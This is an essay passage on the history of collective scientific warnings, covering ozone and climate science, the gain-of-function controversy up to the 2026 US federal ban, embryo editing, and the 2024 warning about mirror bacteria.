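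Observation mattered more after the treaty. About two weeks after the signing, an Antarctic expedition announced high levels of chlorine and the worst spring ozone loss yet. In March 1988 an international panel found that ozone had also thinned over North America, Europe and other populated regions, and it blamed CFCs for the hole. *Du Pont*, a campaign group's case study, quotes a letter from the start of that month in which DuPont's chairman told senators that the evidence did not justify "dramatic CFC emission reductions". By the end of the month, the company had announced that it would stop making CFCs. Governments later replaced the 50% cut with a complete phase-out, and by 2017 they had eliminated 99% of the substances the treaty controls.

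### Climate warnings on request, 1965 to 1985

The 1965 climate warning came in a general review of pollution by President Johnson's science advisers. Physics Today's *Climate science 50 years later* calls it the first official climate warning from scientists to policymakers. Charles Keeling, who had begun continuous measurements of carbon dioxide in 1958, helped write the review's 23-page appendix on the gas. Five years of data showed a rise of 1.36%. The advisers expected an increase of nearly 25% by 2000, which might cause "measurable and perhaps marked changes in climate", as quoted in Climate Files' *1965 President's Science Advisory Committee Report on Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide*. Keeling's data made the warning possible, but the warning appeared in November 1965 because the White House was reviewing pollution.

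An official request also prompted the Charney report of 1979. The White House science office asked the National Academy of Sciences how far it could trust existing studies of carbon dioxide, and nine scientists under the meteorologist Jule Charney met for five days that July. They estimated that *climate sensitivity*, the eventual warming if carbon dioxide in the air doubles, was about 3°C, with a probable error of 1.5°C either way. The range came largely from two groups' computer models, which gave roughly 2°C and 4°C, and the scientists added half a degree at each end.

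The estimate has held up well. The Conversation's *40 years ago scientists predicted climate change and hey they were right* compares it with the next four decades, when carbon dioxide rose by about 21% and temperature by 0.66°C, which corresponds to a sensitivity of about 2.5°C. The comparison is rough, because other pollutants also affect temperature and the oceans had not finished warming. The official who wrote the foreword to the report, the National Research Council's *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (1979), was worried about that delay. He wrote that the ocean would slow any visible change, so "a wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late". Molina and Rowland had made a similar point about CFCs.

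In October 1985 scientists from 29 countries met at Villach in Austria, at a conference organised by two UN agencies and an international council of scientists. Researchers had recently found that methane, CFCs and other gases together might warm the planet about as much as carbon dioxide, so the combined effect of all these gases could equal that of doubled carbon dioxide by the 2030s. The participants warned that in the first half of the next century the temperature could rise more than it ever had in human history, and urged governments to start considering a treaty. The organisers had scheduled the meeting as part of a series, but the new results made its conclusions more urgent than those of a similar meeting five years earlier.

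### The summer of 1988

On 23 June 1988, during a severe drought and heatwave, the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee that he was 99% certain the recent warming was not natural variation. Newspapers around the world reported it. He had told senators much the same the previous November, and hardly anyone noticed. By June he had a few more months of record temperatures to show, but the main difference was the weather. Senator Timothy Wirth, who arranged the hearing, later said that he had picked a date when Washington was usually at its hottest. Wirth was acting as a policy entrepreneur, using the heatwave to draw attention to a witness he had ready.

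Hansen spoke only for himself, but a collective warning followed four days later, when more than 300 scientists and officials met in Toronto. They compared the possible consequences of changing the atmosphere to those of nuclear war and called for a 20% cut in carbon dioxide emissions by 2005. The heatwave brought the conference publicity but cannot have triggered it, because the Canadian government had planned the meeting long before. The case resembles that of the imaginary chemists whose letter came out a week after a factory spill.

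The ozone talks also influenced how governments organized the assessment of climate science. Benedick says that in the summer of 1987, while preparing for Montreal, he proposed a formal international body to assess climate science, because governments would take a large and diverse group more seriously than a few self-selected experts. Some officials hostile to environmental rules backed the idea, hoping it would give governments more control over the science. Governments founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988.

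### The mass statements

Three large petitions followed. The physicist Henry Kendall organised the first with the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group. William Ripple, an ecologist at Oregon State University, led the other two.

| Statement | Published | Signatories | Occasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Scientists' Warning to Humanity | November 1992 | About 1,700, including most living science Nobel laureates | Five months after the Earth Summit in Rio |
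| A Second Notice | 13 November 2017 | 15,364 from 184 countries | 25th anniversary of the first; UN climate talks under way in Bonn |
| Warning of a Climate Emergency | 5 November 2019 | 11,258 from 153 countries | 40th anniversary of the first World Climate Conference; UN talks due in December |

Anniversaries and diplomacy explain these dates better than any discovery. The 1992 warning came too late to affect the Rio negotiations, though the summit had made its subject prominent. Both the 1992 warning and the 2017 statement covered forests, fisheries and population growth as well as climate. The central estimate of climate science had hardly changed in the meantime, and in 2013 the IPCC still gave Charney's range of 1.5 to 4.5°C. Measured warming had increased, so the organisers had worse figures each time, but they had no particular reason to publish in one year rather than the next.

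Large numbers of signatures are also weaker evidence than they look, because most signatories were not climate specialists. More than 4,000 scientists, including over 70 Nobel laureates, signed the Heidelberg Appeal. Opponents of climate policy have often cited it as proof that science supported their position, but Benedick points out that it never mentions the climate.

Ripple's group now publishes an annual report instead of a petition. *The 2025 state of the climate report* (Ripple, Wolf and colleagues, 2025) had thirteen authors. The Corvallis Advocate's *Prof. Ripple's Annual Report* (2026) counts the report published on 14 October 2026 as the seventh in the series. That report found seven of sixteen "vital signs", such as ocean heat and glacier thickness, at record extremes. Desdemona Despair's *Seven of 16 planetary vital signs are at record extremes, scientists report* (2026) reproduces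 the text, which calls climate destabilisation "a diagnosis of the present" and no longer a warning for the future. The report cites July 2026, the hottest month ever measured in the contiguous United States, but an annual series comes out whether or not there is a heatwave. Like the 2025 report, it appeared a few weeks before the annual UN climate conference.

### Scientific reticence

*Scientific reticence and sea level rise* (Hansen 2007) argued that climate scientists, whom critics have often accused of alarmism, were holding back about the chance that the polar ice sheets would break up and raise the sea by metres. Hansen thought that because ice sheets and energy systems respond slowly, a disaster might already be unavoidable by the time scientists felt sure enough to speak.

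Hansen called this habit *scientific reticence* and traced it partly to the scientific method, which rewards doubt and careful qualification. He also thought that speaking out harmed careers. In *Business As Usual Will Cause Catastrophic Sea Level Rise* (Hansen 2007), he recalls that after he published a 1981 paper on the likely effects of fossil fuels, the US Department of Energy reversed a decision to fund his group and criticised parts of the paper. This is one man's experience, and he was unusually outspoken. A commentary on BioEd Online reported that Hansen's impatience with caution made other scientists uncomfortable.

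Six years later, a group of historians and scientists looked for broader evidence by comparing earlier projections with what happened. *Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) concluded that scientists tended to understate change, a bias it called "erring on the side of least drama", and that IPCC assessments had under-predicted at least some important features of warming. Sea level is the clearest example. Pieuvre, a French-language news site, describes two studies that Oreskes has cited. A 2008 study found that the sea had risen faster than two of three IPCC reports had forecast. A 2009 review of hundreds of climate studies found that scientists had underestimated change on several subjects and overestimated it on none.

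Brysse and colleagues also examined predictions about Arctic ozone and the West Antarctic ice sheet. They suggested that scientists' ideals of restraint and objectivity make dramatic results feel less scientific, so researchers demand stronger evidence before publishing them. The IPCC's 2007 sea-level forecast shows how understatement can be unintentional. The IPCC projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century but left out any future acceleration in ice flow, because it found no adequate basis for a number in the published research. Readers could easily mistake this range for a complete forecast.

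Three IPCC reports are a very small sample, and the bias does not seem to extend to temperature, the most closely watched quantity. dana1981 (2013) argues in *IPCC model global warming projections have done much better than you think* that the temperature forecasts were good. Brysse and colleagues also acknowledged some over-predictions, though fewer than under-predictions.

Reticence is also hard to tell from ignorance. Modellers greatly underestimated the ozone hole, but they were not toning down their results. Their models left out the chemical reactions on the surface of ice particles in polar clouds that turned out to cause the hole. Molina and Rowland had admitted in 1974 that almost nothing was known about reactions on particles. The British team's hesitation is better evidence for Hansen's view, since the team doubted its own measurements because they were so dramatic.

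Even if scientists do understate, they shouldn't necessarily speak more forcefully. As a negotiator, Benedick told his delegation never to exaggerate the science, because that would give opponents an easy target. He thinks some environmental groups exaggerated after the summer of 1988, and that the American public lost interest when the disasters they described didn't arrive soon. But his example concerns campaigners more than scientists, and Hansen was asking scientists to report fears they already had. Reticence also explains the tone of the climate warnings better than their timing. The president's advisers were cautious in 1965, but they did warn him, 23 years before Hansen's testimony made the front pages.

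## Accidents and press attention: gain-of-function research since 2011

James Hansen's climate warning reached the front pages in 1988 because he repeated it during a heatwave. In July 2014 a series of accidents in American government laboratories gave critics of *gain-of-function research* a similar chance to get attention. The term covers experiments that give an organism new abilities, and here it means those that could make a pathogen more transmissible or more deadly. Some scientists had objected to this research since early 2012. The researchers themselves had paused part of it that January, but under pressure from the press and the US government, and their letter announcing the pause mostly defended the work.

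### The ferret experiments

H5N1 is a strain of bird influenza that has killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it. Most of them probably caught it from birds, since the virus does not spread easily between people. In 2011 two groups altered H5N1 so that it passed through the air between ferrets, which researchers commonly use to study how influenza spreads among people. Ron Fouchier led one group, at Erasmus Medical Centre in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who has laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, led the other. Both groups wanted to find out whether H5N1 could cause a human pandemic, and which changes in wild viruses health authorities should watch for.

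An influenza virus that spread like seasonal flu and was even a tenth as deadly as H5N1 would cause a catastrophe. Ferrets are an imperfect guide to humans, so nobody knew whether the altered viruses could do so. The most common fear was that terrorists or a hostile state would use the published details to make a weapon. Others worried more that the viruses would escape from a laboratory by accident.

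Fouchier described his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011, according to *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*. Unlike the biologists at the 1973 Gordon Conference, the virologists in Malta issued no letter, and the public alarm did not begin there. In November Fouchier told *Science*'s news service that he had made "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". On 7 January 2012 a *New York Times* editorial titled "An Engineered Doomsday" argued that the research should never have been done.

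By then the US government had stepped in. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the government on legitimate research that could be misused, had reviewed both papers before publication. On its advice, officials asked *Science* and *Nature* on 20 December to print the main conclusions but leave out details that would help someone copy the work. The board could not force the journals to comply. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) recounts that the board changed its position in March 2012, voting unanimously to publish a revised version of one paper in full and 12 to 6 to do the same with the other.

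### The moratorium of January 2012

On 20 January 2012, 39 influenza researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause on any research that could make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* (2012) quotes their letter. They wrote that a "perceived fear" of an accidental release had caused "intense public debate", assured the public that highly trained people had done the experiments in secure laboratories, and said they would use the pause to explain the benefits. The letter was a call for a moratorium but not really a collective warning, because they did not say that the work was dangerous.

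Fouchier acknowledged that he and the other organisers acted because they were worried that a government might stop the research, and he added, "It's a pity that it has come to this." Adolfo García-Sastre, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York, was another organiser. On the day the letter appeared, he and other researchers petitioned the US government to allow full publication of the two papers, according to a *Science* report cited in TheBlaze's *Scientists put controversial research with deadly lab bred bird flu on hold* (2012).

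The signatories' motives were not entirely defensive. Paul Keim, who chaired the board that had advised withholding the details, promoted a pause together with Fouchier and Kawaoka, and they modelled it partly on the recombinant DNA moratorium. They had promised to pause for only two months but kept to it for a year. But Paul Berg and his colleagues had called their halt in 1974 before any government demanded one, whereas the influenza researchers waited four months after the Malta talk, until officials had intervened and newspapers were attacking them. Outside pressure was therefore the trigger, since it is hard to see why they would have stopped if nobody outside virology had objected.

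By October the three organisers, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka (2012), were arguing in *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended* that researchers should resume work wherever their governments and institutions had approved it. The moratorium ended in January 2013. Kawaoka told reporters that wild viruses already carried some of the relevant mutations, "so that risk already exists in nature" (Scientific American, *Research into Contagious Bird Flu Starts After Moratorium*).

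In February the US Department of Health and Human Services published conditions for funding such experiments with H5N1. One was that the virus produced could also arise through natural evolution. Epstein calls this the "No Blue Sky" principle and thinks it the most important condition. Making a virus that would never arise in nature creates the risk of a pandemic but does little to help prevent one.

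### The accidents of 2014

In June and July 2014, US government laboratories disclosed three mishaps. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had sent out live anthrax bacteria in place of dead ones. Workers at the National Institutes of Health came across vials of smallpox virus, about 35 years after laboratories were supposed to have destroyed or handed over their stocks. The CDC had also accidentally contaminated a mild strain of bird influenza with H5N1. Nobody fell ill, and none of the mishaps involved a virus that scientists had made more dangerous.

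The CDC disclosed the influenza accident on 11 July. Three days later, 18 scientists and other specialists calling themselves the Cambridge Working Group (2014) published a statement on the creation of "potential pandemic pathogens". They wrote that the accidents "remind us of the fallibility of even the most secure laboratories". They said that a new strain of influenza that becomes established in people has historically infected at least a quarter of the world's population within two years. They wanted scientists to curtail the creation of such viruses until someone had made a "quantitative, objective and credible assessment" of the risks and benefits and had compared safer methods. They suggested a modern version of Asilomar as a starting point.

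The statement's first sentence mentions all three accidents, so the group finished the text in the few days before publication. But its members had been concerned for much longer. *A Plea for Caution* (Müller, 2012) had objected in February of that year to laboratories keeping strains of H5N1 that might be adapted to spread among people. In December 2013 a group of scientists and the Foundation for Vaccine Research issued a statement, which Scientific American reported under the headline *A Call for Urgent Talks on Mutant Flu-Strain Research*. The foundation's Peter Hale signed the Cambridge statement seven months later. So did the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Alison Galvani, who had argued that spring that the possible benefits of the experiments did not justify the risk to human life.

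Even closer to the statement's publication, NIH dismissed 11 members of the biosecurity advisory board, which had not met for two years. The blog Avian Flu Diary (2014) pointed out that the statement appeared the next day. Several former members signed it. Losing their seats may have made them more willing to speak, but they didn't mention the dismissals, and one day is very little time for 18 people in three countries to agree on a text.

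The accidents are a better explanation, though their publicity probably mattered more than the accidents themselves. The group stated that American laboratories had been averaging more than two incidents a week with regulated pathogens. Specialists could have organised a letter after any of these, but they did so after three became public in quick succession. These three also made it implausible that only careless institutions had accidents, because they happened at the government's leading laboratories, which should have had the best safety procedures in the country. The accidents triggered the statement and made it more persuasive, but they did not create the concern behind it.

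### The Cambridge group and its opponents

A rival group called Scientists for Science soon replied. It began with 36 scientists from several countries, and CIDRAP's *Scientists voice support for research on dangerous pathogens* reports that they included Fouchier and Kawaoka, who had led the ferret experiments. Neither signed the Cambridge group's statement, whose first signatories were mostly epidemiologists, microbiologists and public health experts, with a few specialists in law and ethics. The statement was therefore closer to a warning from a neighbouring field than to one from within the field, and the people who did the disputed research mostly took the other side.

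Hundreds more people later signed one statement or the other. In *Disparate foundations of scientists’ policy positions on contentious biomedical research*, Edelmann, Moody and Light (2017) used 19,257 of the participants' papers to identify their specialities and collaborators. They found that working in virology or immunology predicted support for the research better than working in public health predicted opposition. That could mean virologists understood the safety measures better or had more to lose from restrictions, but a list of signatures cannot show which.

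The two camps also overlapped. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, signed both statements. In a comment reproduced in NIH's *Gain of Function Deliberative Process Written Public Comments* (2022), he and a co-author said they saw important benefits in the research, worried about its safety and wanted a discussion. Neither supported a moratorium, although both had signed a call to "curtail" the experiments, a word vague enough that people who disagreed about what should happen next could sign the same statement.

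The Cambridge group's argument depends on multiplying a small probability by an enormous harm. In a purely hypothetical case, a laboratory might have a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of starting a pandemic. If the virus infected a quarter of the world's 7.3 billion people (the population in 2014) and killed 1% of those infected, about 18 million people would die. Multiplied by the chance of a pandemic, that is an average of about 1,800 deaths for every year the laboratory operates. Few experiments could justify that many deaths. But if the chance is 1 in a billion, the average falls to about one death every 55 years, and a modest improvement in vaccines would justify the risk. Nobody had a reliable figure for the probability, so the group asked for an assessment first.

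Scientists for Science replied that research on dangerous pathogens "can be performed safely and is essential" for understanding disease. Its members pointed to the money governments had already invested in secure laboratories and training. They also argued that research results are often unexpected and build up slowly, which makes it difficult to weigh risks against benefits accurately. That is a good reason to distrust a precise calculation, but it doesn't show that the benefits are large enough to justify the risks. The difficulty was also a problem for the Cambridge group, because its temporary curb could easily become permanent if no credible assessment was possible.

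One founder of Scientists for Science also thought researchers had to stop trying to "fly below the radar". In Boston University's *Battling Ebola. It's Our Problem, Too*, the founder wrote that the group wanted to inform the public and considered it irrational to ban certain experiments or close facilities. As in 2012, virologists were responding to outside criticism, but this time they didn't offer to pause their research.

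### The funding pause, 2014 to 2017

On 17 October 2014 the White House announced that it would stop funding experiments expected to make certain viruses deadlier or more transmissible through the air in mammals. The pause covered influenza viruses and the coronaviruses that cause the lung diseases SARS and MERS. Agencies could make an exception only for work that was "urgently necessary" for public health or national security. The pause would last until the government adopted a new policy.

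Epstein describes the pause as a response to the summer's accidents. He contrasts it with another policy released on 24 September that told universities how to oversee research that others could misuse. That policy also came soon after the accidents, but the government had published a draft in 2013 and would have issued it anyway.

The pause addressed what critics had been complaining about since 2012, not what had gone wrong that summer. The accidents involved anthrax, smallpox and an ordinary strain of H5N1, and the remedy for them was better handling, which the government pursued through separate safety reviews. The critics had a proposal ready when the accidents opened what Kingdon would call a policy window. The minutes of the advisory board's next meeting, NSABB (2014), record that the incidents had "prompted calls" for an assessment of laboratories doing gain-of-function studies. The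 Cambridge group had made one of those calls, but the accidents also put pressure on officials, so it is hard to say how much the group's statement added.

The government then held two public symposia and commissioned a risk and benefit analysis from a private contractor, which delivered it in April 2016. The advisory board made its recommendations a month later. In December 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a new review process, and the pause ended. Officials above the funding agency would now examine proposals to make viruses that might cause a pandemic. They could still approve them, so the critics had won a three-year pause and closer scrutiny but not a ban.

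### The dispute over the origin of COVID-19

COVID-19 appeared in late 2019 in Wuhan, China, a city with a laboratory that studied coronaviruses. In early 2020 a letter in *The Lancet* said scientists overwhelmingly believed the virus had come from wildlife. Many experts and news outlets dismissed a laboratory leak as a conspiracy theory, but by the spring of 2021 they were taking the idea more seriously. The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* notes that several US agencies, including the CIA, have since favoured a laboratory origin with "low" or "moderate" confidence. Most scientists still think the virus probably passed naturally from animals to people.

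The best-known joint statement by scientists who wanted the question reopened appeared in *Science* on 14 May 2021. Its 18 signatories wrote that an accidental release and a natural origin "both remain viable", and asked for a proper investigation. They were responding to a report in which the World Health Organization and China had called a laboratory accident extremely unlikely, and complained that only 4 of its 313 pages addressed the possibility. The signatories included Lipsitch and two other members of the original Cambridge group, but also Ralph Baric, who had engineered coronaviruses. Their letter made a laboratory accident a respectable subject again, but it was not a collective warning, because they did not say that any line of research was dangerous.

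The origin of the virus also determines whether the harm the Cambridge group warned about has ever occurred. If the virus came from wildlife, that harm has not occurred. If researchers made the virus more dangerous and it then leaked from a laboratory, the group's warning came more than five years earlier. A leak of an unaltered virus collected in the wild would be a different failure from the one that mainly worried the group.

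The pandemic changed the politics even though the question remained open. New rules issued in May 2024 covered more pathogens, but Epstein criticises them for dropping the "No Blue Sky" principle. They were only beginning to take effect when Donald Trump won the presidency again that November. The New Atlantis argues that virologists lost the debate because they treated a political question as a technical one for experts to settle among themselves. This is partly true, but the public might have turned against them anyway. Views about the origin of COVID-19 had split along party lines, and earlier consultation would not necessarily have prevented that.

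In February 2025 about 300 people met at Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary of the recombinant DNA conference. They broadly agreed to rule out mirror life (microbes built from mirror images of the usual biological molecules), but still could not agree on what to do about dangerous pathogens. Wain-Hobson, in *Spineless. Again*, blames this partly on NIH's leaders, who had taken a public position on the influenza experiments but not on mirror life. He is a strong critic of gain-of-function work, but his explanation is plausible, because research that already has laboratories, grants and official supporters is harder to give up than research nobody has done.

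### The federal ban

On 5 May 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for research that might count as "dangerous gain-of-function" and ordered a replacement for the 2024 rules. According to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the policy that followed, the government paused 40 projects. About half were related to tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. There had been no new collective warning by virologists or laboratory accident before the order.

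The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came on 20 July 2026. It prohibits federal funding for work with any biological agent if the work is intended to produce, or has a substantial risk of producing, one of seven outcomes and could have serious consequences for society. The outcomes include making the agent more harmful or transmissible, changing which species it can infect, helping it resist treatments, recreating an extinct pathogen and creating mirror organisms. If a project might produce one of the outcomes, an independent board must first confirm that it falls outside the ban. Researchers who fail to recognise and report banned work can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

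NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) called this the first explicit prohibition on such research. The prohibition applies only to federal funding, however. Banning privately funded experiments would need further legal action, and purely computational work is mostly exempt.

Some of the scientists who had asked for tighter rules were uneasy about this policy. Lipsitch told Huxiu's source that it might prove either too lax or too strict. The text gives some grounds for his concern, since it rules out the riskiest research "in any circumstance" but includes a footnote that calls for weighing the harm against possible medical benefits. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall thought the policy was meant to discourage infectious disease research in general. The American Society for Microbiology objected more narrowly that stopping several broadly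 defined kinds of research would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

The policy gave agencies 120 days, until mid-November, to tell research institutions how to apply it. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Regulatory and Policy Changes* still listed the NIH-identified projects as paused until the agency set its own requirements.

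## Research not yet done: embryo editing and mirror life

The influenza researchers had already made their viruses when the arguments about them began, but biologists have also warned about work nobody had yet done. In 2015 geneticists urged colleagues not to create babies with edited genes, and within four years a Chinese scientist had done so. In 2024 another group asked that nobody build *mirror life*, organisms made from mirror images of the molecules in every known living thing. The ability to build it was still at least a decade away.

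### Edited embryos

Changing the DNA of an egg, a sperm or an early embryo can affect every cell of the resulting person, and that person's descendants. Such editing was a remote prospect until 2012, when Jennifer Doudna, Emmanuelle Charpentier and colleagues turned CRISPR, part of a bacterial defence against viruses, into a cheap tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place. In early 2014 researchers in China reported the birth of monkeys whose DNA they had edited with CRISPR.

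A year later, scientists heard that a paper on edited human embryos would soon be published. On 12 March 2015, in *Nature*, Edward Lanphier and four co-authors asked scientists to stop editing human embryos, even for research. A week later, eighteen people made a narrower appeal in *Science*. They strongly discouraged any attempt to create an edited baby but wanted laboratory research to continue. Doudna was among them, as were Paul Berg and David Baltimore, who had helped organise Asilomar forty years before.

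The expected paper probably triggered Lanphier's article, which began by saying that embryo studies would soon appear. The paper explains the *Science* statement less well, because the statement grew out of a meeting Doudna had organised in January. She later recalled that the edited monkeys had already made her wonder how soon somebody would try the same with people.

Lanphier also had a commercial reason to speak. He ran Sangamo BioSciences, which was testing an HIV treatment that disabled the CCR5 gene in patients' own blood cells, a change their children would not inherit. He and his co-authors wrote that a public outcry over embryo editing could hold back such treatments.

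The paper came out in April. A group in Guangzhou had used CRISPR on 86 embryos that could not have become babies because they had an extra set of chromosomes. It cut the target gene in 28 of the 54 embryos the group tested, but only a few carried the intended repair, and CRISPR also cut in the wrong places. That December an international summit declared it irresponsible to create edited babies until the safety problems were solved and society broadly agreed. The US Congress barred regulators from considering any trial.

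None of this stopped He Jiankui, a researcher in Shenzhen. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls from embryos in which he had tried to disable CCR5, the same gene Sangamo had targeted in adults. The girls' edits did not match the natural mutation he was trying to copy. Several American scientists had known of his plans, and some had told him they disapproved, but none went public. More than 100 Chinese scientists condemned the experiment within about a day. A court later sent him to prison for three years. Zadeh reports in *The Doomsday Organism* that He Jiankui still expects to be remembered as a pioneer.

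In March 2019 eighteen people from seven countries called in *Nature* for a global moratorium on creating edited babies, lasting perhaps five years. A country could then allow it, but only after giving public notice and consulting others. Charpentier and Feng Zhang, another developer of CRISPR, signed, but Doudna and Baltimore did not. Of the eighteen, only Berg had also signed the 2015 *Science* statement.

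Safety and public consent were the main concerns both before and after the birth, but the demands changed. In 2015 the signatories mostly asked scientists to hold back, while in 2019 they wanted governments to make formal commitments, because one man had shown that an appeal to colleagues was not enough. Governments never adopted the moratorium as proposed, but in 2021 China made it a crime to implant edited embryos. *The Biorisk Question*, an essay from the biotechnology company Asimov, says more than 70 countries outlaw heritable editing.

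The first gene-edited babies were born more than three and a half years after the 2015 statements. That was long enough to prepare rules, but CRISPR was cheap, and fertility clinics around the world already knew how to handle embryos.

In May 2025 three organisations representing gene therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year moratorium on embryo editing. One was the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, which Lanphier had chaired in 2015. By that autumn several American start-ups were working on embryo editing, and one, Preventive, had raised about $30 million from investors. The gene therapy companies still had their own treatments to protect from a scandal, but the start-ups now had a financial reason to disagree with them.

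### Why mirror bacteria might be dangerous

Many of the molecules in living things come in two forms that are mirror images, like a pair of hands. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed nucleotides. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. It could work just as well as an ordinary bacterium, but evolution could never produce one, because all these molecules would have to flip at once.

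A molecule that binds one form usually can't bind its mirror image, just as a left hand doesn't fit a right-handed glove. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) argued that immune systems depend on such fits at several stages. Immune cells detect invaders with receptors that are also handed. They then cut the invader's proteins into fragments and display them, which helps prompt the body to make antibodies. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted this cutting and did not reliably trigger antibodies.

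Bacteria constantly enter the body through small breaks in the skin and gut, and the immune system normally kills them. Mirror bacteria might instead keep multiplying in almost any animal or plant. They would not need to produce a toxin to cause harm. John Glass, who builds synthetic cells at the J. Craig Venter Institute in California, compared the effect of this growth to the mucus that suffocates people with cystic fibrosis.

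Much of the world's food would have the wrong handedness for mirror bacteria, but some nutrients, such as glycerol, are symmetrical and suit both kinds of life. Ordinary *E. coli* can grow without any handed nutrients, so a mirror version should be able to as well. It would probably grow slowly, but the viruses that kill bacteria could not infect it, and many predators might be unable to digest it. A hypothetical cell that doubled once a day without losses would have about a billion descendants after a month.

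Scientists could make mirror bacteria dependent on a nutrient found only in laboratories. Adamala and colleagues replied that such safeguards can fail, and that other people could fairly easily remove them once a safe version existed. They thought mirror drugs or resistant crops could protect only a fraction of what was at risk.

### How the builders changed their minds

Chemists at Purdue University described the danger in 1992, after another team had made the first mirror protein. They pointed out that mirror organisms would be immune to attack by normal life. *Wired* magazine repeated the point in 2010, as Smith (2025) recalled in *Opening remarks* at a workshop on the subject. Neither led to a collective warning. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, says the argument was still almost entirely theoretical.

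In February 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest bold projects for the US National Science Foundation, and they chose mirror bacteria. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. The biologists hoped to learn how cells work and to use mirror microbes to make long-lasting drugs. The foundation gave about $4 million to a team that included Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota (Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* reports $3 million). Chinese and European agencies funded related work.

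Glass, who was at the Virginia meeting, told Ornes that "there was not an immunologist or an infectious disease person in the room". The specialists also knew little of one another's progress. Chemists were making ever larger mirror molecules, while synthetic biologists were getting closer to building an ordinary cell from scratch. Someone who combined the two lines of work could make a mirror cell.

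That same year, the foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, began paying Kevin Esvelt of MIT to study biological risks, including mirror life. Esvelt had helped invent gene drives, which can spread a genetic change through a wild population, and had then urged caution about them. The more he read about mirror life, the more worried he became. In February 2022 he described the problem to Relman over dinner, hoping to hear that he had missed something.

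Relman couldn't find a mistake, and neither could the ecologists and immunologists he consulted. He then worked with Jack Szostak, a Nobel laureate at the University of Chicago, and a group that came to include Adamala. By early 2024 they were asking experts to disprove the claim that mirror cells would threaten humanity's existence.

The immunologist Timothy Hand at first thought, "Who cares if it's a mirror?", because the body can make antibodies against almost any shape. He changed his mind when he considered that immune cells have to detect an invader before the body makes any antibodies. Glass became convinced that spring, after Relman and a biologist from Open Philanthropy took him through the arguments on both sides. He said he felt ill when he saw where twenty years of his own work might lead.

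The group spent the second half of 2024 writing, and briefed the White House, the United Nations and several governments before publishing. The warning appeared in *Science* on 12 December, alongside a 299-page technical report. Its 38 authors wrote that most of them had been sceptical at first and that their analysis was "necessarily uncertain". They wanted a halt to all research aimed at creating mirror organisms unless strong evidence of safety emerged. They also asked governments to prevent anyone from making a full mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. They wanted no new limits on mirror molecules for drugs.

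A finished review prompted the warning about mirror life, not an accident, a rival or a new experiment. The review began because a foundation looking for possible catastrophes paid somebody to investigate this one. Adamala and colleagues say that technical progress had made such an analysis more necessary. That progress also helps to explain why experts listened in 2022 when they hadn't in 1992. But the people at the Virginia meeting worked in the same fields, and they were only excited by the prospect of making mirror life.

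The source of the money is open to criticism. Zadeh points out that the foundation is close to effective altruism, a movement whose interest in the distant future leads many members to give great weight to unlikely disasters. That explains why the question received funding, but not why Adamala and Glass accepted a conclusion that went against their own plans. Some signatories do now have an interest in maintaining attention on the issue, because they have since co-founded a non-profit, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which Coefficient Giving helps to pay for.

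### The objections

Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China, who makes mirror molecules, says that mirror organisms are "far beyond the reach of present-day science". Andrew Ellington, a synthetic biologist at the University of Texas, says the warning is far too early and ranks the danger at "position 382 on my list". Adamala replies that scientists usually wait for something to happen before they act, which would be too late with mirror life. Both sides broadly agree that nobody can build such an organism soon, and disagree mainly about whether that is a reason to wait.

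Ellington also doubts the biology. He says a mirror bacterium would face fierce competition from organisms suited to this world's food, and that the signatories have not taken this seriously enough. Other critics note that some sugar chains on cell surfaces already exist in both mirror-image forms, and that immune systems recognise both. The signatories have a reasonable answer about food, but the evidence on immunity comes from single molecules, and immune systems might detect a whole bacterium in some other way. Ireland (2026), in *Danger in the mirror*, describes simulations suggesting that few existing antibiotics would work, but calls the evidence that the microbes could evade immune defences less certain. Laboratories could test more of this with mirror molecules, without building anything alive.

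The argument about lost research is mainly about the ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins. A mirror ribosome could make drugs much more efficiently than chemists can, and Zhu has spent a decade trying to build one. Glass and Adamala regard it as a major step towards a living mirror cell. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert in Britain, would rather nobody made one, but could accept its use outside cells if researchers promised never to put it into a cell. The signatories' assurance that useful research can continue is therefore only partly true, and how much can continue depends on which work is restricted.

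Alexander Titus, a member of a US commission on biotechnology, complains that the warning distracts from real biological threats and could become a case of "the boy who cried wolf". Another worry is that a long public report might attract the wrong people to the idea. Two of the signatories acknowledged in Think Global Health that an extremist group might want mirror bacteria. But the idea had been in print since 1992, and a terrorist could do nothing with it at present. Secrecy would also have kept out the critics the group needed to check its reasoning.

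### The response in 2025 and 2026

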